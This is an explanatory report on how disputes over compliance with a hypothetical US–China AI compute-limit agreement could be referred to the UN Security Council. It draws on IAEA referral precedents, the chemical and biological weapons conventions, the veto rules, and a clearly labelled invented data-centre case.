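# Security Council Referral and US–China Disputes over Compliance with an AI Agreement

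## Inspectors, the Security Council and a possible US–China agreement on AI

States that agree to limit a weapon or a technology usually want a way to check on one another. They can set up an inspectorate, an international body whose staff visit sites, read instruments and go through records, then report whether each state is keeping the agreement. The best-known inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors cannot punish anyone, but if they find something wrong, the agency's governing board can formally report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which is called a referral.

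The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the UN General Assembly for two-year terms. Unlike any inspectorate, the Council can give orders that bind every UN member, impose economic sanctions and authorise military force. A resolution on a matter of substance needs at least nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. An abstention does not count as a veto.

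Most experience with Security Council referral concerns states without a veto, such as Iraq, North Korea and Iran. But the United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to an agreement limiting artificial intelligence, both have a veto. No such agreement exists, so evidence on how a dispute under it would unfold has to come from nuclear, chemical, biological and trade agreements, and from draft AI treaties that researchers have published.

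### Detecting, judging, ordering, enforcing

People often use "enforcing" an agreement to mean any of four things: detecting a possible violation, deciding whether it broke the rules, setting a penalty, and imposing that penalty. In a speeding case, for example, a camera records a car at 80 in a 50 zone. A magistrate decides whether the driver broke the law, considering any defence, such as that the car was an ambulance. The magistrate then sets a fine, and a bailiff collects it if the driver does not pay.

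Inspectors and national intelligence services detect violations. They report facts, such as a missing seal or a meter that ran high for a week. Judging means deciding whether those facts amount to a breach of the rule. The facts rarely settle this alone, because the accused state will have an explanation and the rule may have more than one reading. At the IAEA, the governing board, which is made up of states, makes this decision rather than the inspectors. Its formal decision that a state has broken its obligations is called a non-compliance finding. Agreements can also leave the judging to a court or a panel. When a third party's decision binds both sides, lawyers call the process adjudication.

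Ordering a remedy means telling the violator what it must do, such as shut a plant, hand over material or let inspectors back in. Enforcing the remedy means making the violator comply if it refuses, through sanctions, force or withholding something it wants. A referral moves a case from a body that can judge it to one that can also give orders, but does not itself order or enforce a remedy.

Each of the four has its own requirements. Detection requires instruments and access, while enforcement requires states that are willing to accept some harm to themselves, and better instruments do not make them willing. The veto blocks Security Council orders and any enforcement that depends on them, but it does not stop inspectors from reading meters or governments from acting on their own.

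### What the two countries have agreed on AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after the two governments recognised a need for them, according to Camp and Bachman (2025) in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. They call the results modest. The most important came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems.

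The subject came up again in September 2026, under President Donald Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington within days, and both governments then published what they had agreed. China's version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists two commitments on AI, both under the seventh item: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

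The American version has the same two commitments in different words. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and announced that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list has "AI" throughout. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House also left "incident" undefined. Undefined terms hardly matter for a telephone line, since each government can decide for itself when to call, but they would matter a great deal in an agreement with limits, because nobody can judge whether a party has broken a rule until the parties settle what its terms mean. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit and described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

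Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and accounts of what they agreed on AI diverge further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. It says Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains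 under human control".

A promise that one side describes on television and the other omits from its record is a weak basis for an accusation. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Compliance would also be hard to inspect, because there would be little outward evidence of whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved a machine's proposal.

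The firmest constraint on Chinese computing power is US export controls, which Washington imposes alone. They limit which AI chips Chinese buyers may have, and Bessent said in the same interview that the best chip China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China has not consented to the controls, so a breach violates American law, not an agreement between the two countries.

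At the end of 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue, an incident channel and some statements of principle, but no treaty on AI, no agreed limit on training, and no inspectors. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She thought the leaders did not need one yet and only had to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. After the summit, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also professed the value of AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

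Roytburg reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements acceptable to everyone, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. The closest government proposal, Bessent's notification mechanism, would have each country report incidents to the other but would not let either check on the other.

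### Two views of the UN's role

The United States objects in principle to international control of AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the reasons to the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. In the plan, the administration objected that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. It would rather see other countries adopt American technology and standards. Kratsios also doubted that AI poses an existential risk, calling concern about it an "ideological fixation".

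The US position had not softened a year later. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios defended the new dialogue with China but insisted, as quoted by Stan, that it must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

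China appeals to equality among states. Its representatives said at the UN in September 2025 that every nation should have a seat at the table, so that AI governance does not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for consensus-based norms and standards and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", clearly a reference to American export controls. China's action plan of July 2025 treats the UN as the main forum for AI governance. Xi repeated the call for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. CSIS believes China's strategic aim is to blunt American leadership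 in AI and gain soft power while Washington withdraws.

The statements do not support the conclusion that China would accept UN enforcement of an AI agreement and the United States would not. China's position is about who should write the rules, and China can block rules that require consensus. Whether it would consent to foreign inspectors in its data centres is a separate question. The US rejection of global governance appears to leave room for an agreement with one other country, but it would be much harder to reconcile with a clause that sends disputes to the UN.

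### An invented case

The agreement, data centre and intelligence in the following case are invented. Suppose the United States and China have signed an agreement with a training compute limit, which caps the arithmetic operations anyone may use to train one AI model at 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. An inspectorate has power meters at large data centres in both countries, and its governing board can refer a violation to the Security Council.

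The meters at a Chinese data centre show that its chips ran hard for about nine days. American intelligence suggests that the operator was training a single model and used 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. The centre has 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips designed for AI. Each can perform at most 990×10^12 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, because chips wait for data and for each other; suppose that this one achieves 40 per cent. The centre's working speed is then

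10,000 × 990×10^12 × 0.40 = 3.96×10^18 FLOP per second,

and the time for the whole run is

3×10^24 ÷ 3.96×10^18 ≈ 758,000 seconds, or about 8.8 days.

The run passes the cap just before the end of the third day. The H100 is a plausible choice of chip because the H200, which China may buy under licence, has the same peak speed and differs mainly in its memory.

Nine days is very little time for diplomacy. By the time a board has met, the training run is probably over and the model's owners can copy it. An order to stop training would come too late, so the remedy would have to specify whether China must delete the finished model, lock it away or let inspectors examine it.

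The meter readings alone do not establish a violation. Three separate models, trained one after another at exactly 10^24 FLOP each, would take the same 8.8 days on the same chips and draw the same power, and all three would be lawful. A single run that achieved only 13 per cent of the chips' maximum would also end at about the cap, although the chips would probably draw somewhat less power. The centre may also have trained nothing and spent the time answering users' queries. China says there were three models. The United States says there was one and that it has proof from its national technical means (its own satellites, signals intelligence and other sensors), but it will not show all of that proof for fear of losing the source. The inspectors have detected heavy use of the chips. Somebody still has to judge whether that use was a violation, and if the question goes to the Security Council,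 China can veto the resolution.

The same dispute could arise with the countries reversed. Suppose the data centre is in Texas, the chips and readings are identical, and Chinese intelligence points to a single run of 3×10^24 FLOP. The American company that owns the centre says that it trained three models and refuses to open its records to foreigners, citing trade secrets. The US government may not know for certain whether the company is telling the truth, but it denies the violation and can veto any resolution that China brings. American officials who wanted the Security Council to act in the first case would now have good reason to be glad that it cannot, while Chinese officials would now want it to act.

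## How an inspectorate's finding reaches the Security Council

In the hypothetical case, China and the United States could use their vetoes only after the inspectorate's governing board sent the dispute to the Security Council. The IAEA has more experience with such referrals than any other inspectorate. Its board has reported six states to the Council since 1991, none of them a permanent member, and its rules are the obvious model for a referral clause in an AI agreement.

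### The route on paper

Article XII.C of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, sets out the route. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who heads the agency. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board of Governors, 35 member states that meet about five times a year. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and it "shall report the non-compliance" to the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Diplomats use "referral" as shorthand, but Findlay (2016) points out in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that the legal documents use only the term "reporting".

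Under Article III.B.4, a matter can also reach the Council without a prior finding that a state broke a rule. If the agency's work raises questions "within the competence of the Security Council", meaning questions of international peace and security, the agency "shall notify" the Council.

The Board can take either step by a simple majority of the members who vote, and no member has a veto. China and Russia can oppose a report to the Council and lose, as they did in September 2026.

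More people now take part than the drafters of the 1950s expected. A safeguards department of inspectors, analysts and other experts looks for violations ("safeguards" are the agency's checks on nuclear material). The department puts most of the violations it finds in an annual report, if it reports them at all. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that the department has kept special reports to the Board for violations where the state made inspection impracticable, material had gone or might have gone to a forbidden or unknown use, or something hinted at an interest in weapons. The director-general may also try to settle the matter with the state before the Board hears of it. Findlay adds that directors-general are now closely involved in drafting the reports, "for better or worse".

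In an AI inspectorate built this way, the case of the Chinese data centre could stall at several points. An analyst would first have to decide that nine days of heavy chip use deserved more than a line in the annual report. The director-general might then spend some weeks asking Beijing for the training records. The governing board would have something to vote on only after those steps.

### How "shall report" became a choice

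The Board's duty to report applies only after it finds non-compliance, but the agency's members have never agreed on what non-compliance is. Findlay writes that they have not even tried. The agency's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which would cover a late form as well as a secret reactor, but the agency's staff, not the Board, wrote the glossary.

The safeguards agreements give the Board more latitude. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each signs an agreement that lets inspectors check for "diversion", the use of nuclear material for weapons. Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", the Board "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C, once the state has had every reasonable opportunity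 to reassure the Board.

Experts disagree about whether "may" leaves the Board free not to report. Findlay thinks that the agreements give the agency flexibility over what counts as non-compliance and whether to report it. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that the word only gives the Board the power to act. On his account, the negotiators knew that inspectors would seldom be able to prove diversion, and they wanted the Board to be able to act on strong suspicion. A Board that had made a finding would still have to report it. His evidence is one delegation's record, a review of the negotiations by American participants, but it does explain why the paragraph refers to Article XII.C at all. The Board has acted as if it could choose whether to report.

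Paragraph 19 also sets a low standard of proof, and an AI agreement that copied it would substantially change the invented case. Inspectors cannot distinguish one forbidden run from three lawful ones using the power meters alone, so without the training records they would be unable to verify that no violation had occurred. The board could then find against China without establishing that the large run took place. Carlson, however, says the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the Board may not treat ignorance of a purpose as proof of a bad one. But he also thinks that a state that fails to declare material has to explain itself, and that refusing to cooperate can itself be non-compliance. China would presumably oppose wording like paragraph 19's in the negotiations, and so would American companies with trade secrets in Texas.

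The director-general acquired his own discretion over reporting non-compliance in 2003. Inspectors were investigating nuclear activities that Iran had concealed, and the administration of President George W. Bush pressed the agency's staff to use the word "non-compliance", which it expected to lead automatically to a report to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want the word used yet. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director-general, consulted the agency's lawyers. According to Findlay, they concluded that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board and whether to use the term, and that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. ElBaradei's report of 10 November 2003 accordingly used "breaches", as did the Board's resolution.

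If the terms are equivalent, a report of breaches should have set off the same duties as a report of non-compliance. It did not, because governments had come to treat the word "non-compliance" as the trigger, and everyone present could avoid saying it. Findlay found that the staff had not used the word in any new case since.

The Board gave South Korea the same latitude in 2004. Inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had for years made small amounts of fissile material, which can fuel a bomb, in undeclared experiments, and that some authorities had at first acted in ways that looked like concealment. The government said it had not known. The Board expressed concern, accepted the assurance and made no finding. Jenkins explains that its members judged that the breach had no implications for peace and security. He thinks later events proved them right, although he would have preferred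 a formal finding, to keep the threshold for future reports low. Washington would certainly cite South Korea in the Texas version of the invented case, where a private company may have broken the cap without the government's knowledge.

Jenkins opposes a precise definition of non-compliance. He argues that a majority of the Board could use it as an excuse not to report a dangerous violation that fell outside the wording. He would rather have the Board reason from past cases, roughly as a common-law court does, but admits that this is hard when the Board does not explain its reasons. Carlson worries that the lack of clarity and consistency could damage the credibility of safeguards, and recommends that the agency and its members agree on a common understanding. Jenkins sat on the Board for Britain during the Iran dispute, so he is defending decisions he took part in. His argument is still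 serious for nuclear material, where states can cheat in ways that no drafter foresaw. An AI agreement could define its central violation far more tightly, because a run either exceeds a compute cap or does not. It would still need a rule for small excesses, honest mistakes and a company that refuses to disclose its records.

Even after a finding, the Board has softened its reports to the Security Council. It reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", which Findlay takes as a signal that the Council should do nothing, and the Council took no action in either case.

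### The cases since 1991

The table lists the states whose breaches have led to special reports. Votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| State | Date | Board's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Non-compliance finding | Report to the Security Council, which condemned Iraq the next month |
| Romania | 1992 | Report "for information" on acts of the former regime | No action by the Council |
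| North Korea | April 1993 | Finding, 28–2–4 | Report; the Council urged North Korea to stay in the NPT |
| North Korea | February 2003 | Further finding, 31–0–2 | Second report |
| Libya | March 2004 | Finding, without a vote | Report "for information"; no action by the Council |
| South Korea | November 2004 | Concern, but no finding | No report |
| Egypt | 2005 | No finding | No report |
| Iran | September 2005 | Finding, 22–1–12 | Report in February 2006, 27–3–5; sanctions followed |
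| Syria | June 2011 | Finding, 17–6–11 | Report; no action by the Council; Board closed the case in September 2026 |
| Iran | June 2025 | Finding, 19–3–11 | Report in September 2026, 23–3–8 |

Published counts of these cases differ because they use different criteria. Findlay lists eight, one for each state whose breaches led to a special report to the Board, the Security Council or both. Carlson lists six, leaving out South Korea and Egypt, where the Board regarded the breaches as very serious but made no finding. Jenkins, writing before the Syrian finding, counted seven cases and five findings. Dates also vary. Carlson dates the finding on Iran to 2006, the year of the report to the Council, although the Board made it in September 2005.

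Findlay observed in 2016 that support for findings had fallen over the years. He blamed a growing split between Western states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, as well as more complicated evidence and accused states that defended each other. Members who did not want to choose a side abstained. The Syrian finding passed with the votes of only 17 of the Board's 35 members, because abstentions do not count.

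Syria's case also shows how long a file can stay open. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Deir al-Zor province in 2007, and Syria did not answer the agency's questions. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in June 2011, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past Secret Nuclear Activities* recounts, and unanimously closed the matter fifteen years later. By then the Assad family had lost power, and the Board credited the new authorities with helping to resolve the outstanding questions, according to Reuters (2026). The change of government, rather than the referral, seems to have resolved the case.

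### Iran, from finding to referral

Iran is the only state for which the Board has let months pass between the finding and the report, and it has done so twice. The case began in 2002 with allegations that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. In November 2003 the Board had ElBaradei's list of breaches but made no finding. A few weeks earlier, in talks with European ministers, Iran had offered to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, bomb material. Jenkins calls the Board's restraint a conscious political decision that almost all members were content with.

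On 24 September 2005, the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" were non-compliance under Article XII.C and raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4. It left the date of the report open in order to keep up diplomatic pressure, and reported Iran 133 days later, on 4 February 2006. China and Russia abstained in September but voted in favour in February. Their support in February gave the referral a weight in the Council that the next referral would lack, and the Council later ordered Iran to stop enrichment and imposed sanctions.

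The second finding concerned old activities. Inspectors had found uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared, and the director-general, by now Rafael Grossi, concluded that three of the sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran offered no technically credible explanation. The Board found in its resolution of 12 June 2025, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 were non-compliance. It added that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and that the matter fell within the Security Council's competence. This met every condition in the Statute for a report, but the Board put off "the timing and content of the report" to a later meeting. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that the resolution passed by 19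 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions; China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then kept inspectors out of the damaged sites, and the agency could no longer account for a stockpile that included an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

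The Board deferred the report again in September 2025, November 2025, March 2026 and June 2026, but it passed resolutions in the meantime. The Board's November 2025 resolution, adopted by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, called for full and prompt cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board recalled the previous year's finding and said it was ready to take up the report.

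The IAEA Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Diplomats said the Board's thirty-fifth member could not vote because it had not paid its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Board asked Grossi to send the UN in New York the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report. The referral imposed no sanctions (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026), and Russia or China could veto any further measures in the Council.

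The finding was made on 12 June 2025 and the report followed on 9 September 2026, 454 days later. While the Board was deciding, an operator could have completed 51 of the invented case's 8.8-day training runs, one after another.

The report was delayed because the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which had drafted the 2025 resolution, wanted to give Iran time to change course. Procedure does not explain the delay, since Jenkins writes that in every case before 2010 except Iran's, the report followed within days of the finding. In their statement presenting the September 2026 text, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four countries called reporting a "mandatory obligation" but also listed the occasions on which the Board had deferred it. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, described the referral as a procedural step that the Statute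 requires. Yet the Board was able to postpone reporting five times, which made it in practice a bargaining tool, and an ineffective one here, since by the sponsors' own account Iran's cooperation got worse.

### Iran's objections

Iran rejects the finding and the referral. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the Board that Article XII.C calls for credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of material. He pointed out that the Board had closed its file on Iran's past activities in December 2015. He also argued that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them, because no country can safely admit inspectors to sites under attack. The agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. In support, he cited the treaty-law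 rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances.

China and Russia sided with Iran. *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, called the 2025 finding "politically motivated" and said that it had paved the way for the attacks and that the referral had no legal basis. Iran's foreign ministry said that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support.

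The argument about diversion is weak, because paragraph 19 does not require the Board to have proof of diversion, and the Board had based its finding on Iran's failure to cooperate. The 2015 decision does not settle much either. Findlay notes that the Board closed its consideration of past weapons work without declaring every issue resolved, and the later dispute was over uranium traces that Iran had still not explained. The attacks are a better defence, but only against the complaints about access after June 2025. They cannot excuse the six years of poor answers before them. Najafi is right that the Board's members are governments and vote as governments. China could raise the same complaint about a finding on its data centre, and the United States about a finding on Texas.

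### Why the route has never led to Washington or Beijing

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the five permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty does not forbid them nuclear weapons or oblige them to accept safeguards. All five have nevertheless signed voluntary-offer agreements with the IAEA. The American agreement took effect in 1980 and the Chinese one in 1989. Each government lists civilian facilities, the agency picks a few to inspect, and the government can later remove a facility from the list.

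Inspectors in these countries can therefore confirm only that material at the chosen sites has stayed in peaceful use or left under the agreed rules. They have no mandate to look for undeclared material elsewhere. If China built a secret enrichment plant for its arsenal, it would not break its NPT commitments, and the Board would have no diversion to find. The lack of findings against the United States and China is thus no evidence of how either would react to one.

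An AI agreement modelled on the two countries' voluntary offers to the IAEA would let each government choose which of its data centres get meters, and neither would choose a data centre where it planned to cheat. The hypothetical agreement would require meters in large data centres in both countries, which is more than either has ever conceded to the IAEA.

### The chemical and biological conventions

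The United States and China have accepted the same rules on chemical weapons as every other party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, in force since 1997, bans these weapons and has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Both countries declare facilities to the inspectorate and admit its inspectors, and any party can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a site it suspects.

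The convention's referral clauses set a higher threshold than the IAEA Statute. The conference of all the parties "shall" bring a compliance problem to the attention of the Security Council and the General Assembly "in cases of particular gravity". The organisation's 41-member executive council can do so directly if the case is also urgent. Somebody has to judge how grave a case is, so "shall" leaves room for choice here too, though the drafters made that plain.

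The voting rule differs more. On matters of substance, the executive council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under that rule, the IAEA's 35-member Board would need 24 votes. The 2026 referral of Iran, with 23, would have failed by one, and the findings of 2005, 2011 and 2025 would have failed by more. Many governments would want to stay out of a dispute between the United States and China, so this rule would probably protect whichever country was accused. The accuser would have a better chance in the full conference, where only the votes cast count.

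The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate and no governing board. Under Article VI, any party that finds another in breach "may lodge a complaint with the Security Council", and should include all possible evidence. The accusing state must detect and first judge the suspected breach itself, but it needs nobody's vote to reach the Council. The Council may then open an investigation, with which every party has promised to cooperate. Under such a clause, the United States in the invented case could take its satellite images directly to the Council, and in the Texas version China could do the same with its own intelligence. Russia became the first country to use Article VI in 2022, when it accused the United States.

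## How the veto works when a permanent member or its ally is accused

If the inspectorate's governing board finds against China and sends its report to the Security Council, the Council's options depend on Article 27 of the United Nations Charter. Any nine members can carry a procedural decision. A substantive decision also needs nine votes, but they must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto.

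Read literally, the phrase "concurring votes" would let a permanent member's abstention block a resolution too, since a state that abstains has not concurred. The Council has ignored that reading since the 1940s, and the International Court of Justice accepted its practice in 1971. In 1965 the United Nations enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the required majority from seven votes to nine.

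### Who decides what is procedural

The Charter does not list which matters are procedural. Members agree that adopting an agenda and inviting someone to speak are procedural. It is harder to classify an investigation, which an accuser would want first.

In June 1945 the four governments that sponsored the founding conference in San Francisco (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China) issued a joint statement on voting, which France endorsed. They agreed that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute, but that a permanent member could veto an investigation, because it might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. They also claimed a veto over the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could therefore veto twice, first to stop a proposal from being treated as procedural and then to defeat the proposal itself.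 The Soviet Union used this "double veto" several times in the 1940s.

The manoeuvre fell out of use after presidents of the Council began to rule on the question themselves. In September 1959, ten members voted to send a subcommittee to make inquiries in Laos, which had accused North Vietnam of aggression. The Soviet Union voted against and insisted that its vote was a veto. The Italian president ruled that the Council was setting up a subsidiary body, a procedural step that could not be vetoed, and the subcommittee went to Laos. Under the Council's rules, such a ruling stands unless the members overturn it, so the accused state needs nine votes to do so. The presidency rotates every month, so the outcome can depend on when a complaint is made.

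If the Council debated the Chinese data centre, the United States would cite the 1959 Laos case to argue that creating a subcommittee is procedural, and China would cite the 1945 statement to argue that it can be vetoed. If the Council debated the Texas site instead, the two would probably swap arguments, and American diplomats would have to defend the Soviet position of 1959. Even if a subcommittee were created, it could only ask to see the training records, because a procedural vote cannot oblige a government to open a data centre.

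### The duty to abstain

Article 27 also provides that in decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under it the Council may investigate, call on the parties to negotiate, or recommend terms. The abstention rule does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace.

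*In Hindsight* (2014), published by the independent monitoring organisation Security Council Report, lists four conditions for the duty to abstain. The decision must not be procedural, it must fall under Chapter VI (or under the Charter's provision on regional settlement), there must be a dispute, and the member must be a party to it. The duty applies to elected members as well as permanent ones, but it does not limit the veto over Chapter VII decisions. In 1945 the great powers were willing to accept that no state should judge its own case when the Council was only making recommendations, but they would not join an organisation that could coerce them against their will.

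Members had doubts about the rule from the beginning. At the Council's seventh meeting, in 1946, the Netherlands asked whether the parties to the dispute under discussion should vote, according to Security Council Report's *S/PV.7*. In 1947, Britain did not vote on its complaint against Albania over mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships. The last clear case was in 1960, when Argentina, then an elected member, did not vote on its complaint that Israel had abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. In August 2008, when France circulated a draft calling for an end to the fighting between Russia and Georgia, Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) presented the rule as a little-used curiosity. In 2014, the year Russia vetoed a draft on Crimea, Australia and Ukraine asked the Council to apply the rule. A study of the veto by Security Council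 Report (2026) treats "resuscitating" it as an idea for reform.

An accused state can avoid the duty to abstain in several ways. It can deny that there is a dispute and call the matter a "situation", a separate term in the Charter. It can argue that the draft belongs under Chapter VII, particularly if the sponsors have not named a chapter. If an inspectorate made the referral, China could also argue that its disagreement is with the inspectorate and that the United States is only an interested member of the Council. If the United States lodged the complaint itself, as the Biological Weapons Convention allows its parties to do, the dispute between the two states would be much harder to deny.

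### The invented case, vote by vote

The Council could take four kinds of decision on the data centre.

| Decision | Votes needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put the inspectors' finding on the agenda | Nine, no veto | Public debate; the head of the inspectorate can brief members |
| Send investigators | Nine; members disagree on whether a veto applies | A report by the Council's own team, if the accused admits it |
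| Recommend that the accused open its training records | Nine; both parties should abstain, but other permanent members can veto | No legal obligation |
| Order the accused to delete the model, or impose sanctions | Nine; every permanent member can veto, including the accused | Binds all UN members |

How these rules would work depends on who sits on the Council. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* lists the fifteen members as of July 2026 in its record of a vote on Iran. Six belonged to NATO: the United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia. The others were Bahrain, China, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama, Russia and Somalia.

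The nine-vote rule for putting a matter on the agenda favours whichever country has more supporters on the Council that year. If China were accused, the United States would need only three votes from outside NATO to get the finding onto the agenda. If the United States were accused and the NATO members united against a debate, China would need all nine votes from outside NATO, including that of Bahrain, where the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters. One abstention would then keep the Texas case off the agenda without anyone casting a veto. China would probably still get its meeting, because members seldom go that far to prevent a discussion.

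A recommendation would be harder to pass than the duty to abstain suggests. If China and the United States both honour that duty, a draft needs nine votes from the remaining thirteen members. If China is the accused, Russia is not a party to the dispute and can veto the draft on China's behalf. If the United States is the accused, Britain or France can do the same, though they would hardly need to, because the Council's five NATO members besides the United States could hold the draft to eight votes by abstaining.

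The accused state can itself veto a binding order. Before the Council can use Chapter VII, it must also determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP might not qualify. The two governments could write into their agreement that exceeding the cap counts as a threat to the peace, but the Council would still have to agree, in a vote that the accused could veto.

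Permanent members have vetoed draft resolutions about their own conduct. The United States vetoed a draft in 1986 on a court judgment that Nicaragua had won against it, and in December 1989 it joined Britain and France in vetoing a draft that deplored its invasion of Panama. Russia vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Permanent members also use the veto to protect allies. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza, where its ally Israel was fighting, and Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025) noted that it had done so before.

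### Russia's biological weapons complaint

The closest precedent for the Texas version of the case is Russia's complaint of October 2022, which formally accused another permanent member, the United States, of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia alleged that the US Defense Department had paid for military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine. The convention's parties had considered the same allegations in Geneva that September and had failed to agree on a conclusion.

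Russia's draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate the claims against the United States and Ukraine. The commission was to report by 30 November, in time for a conference of the convention's parties that opened that week. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the draft, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained.

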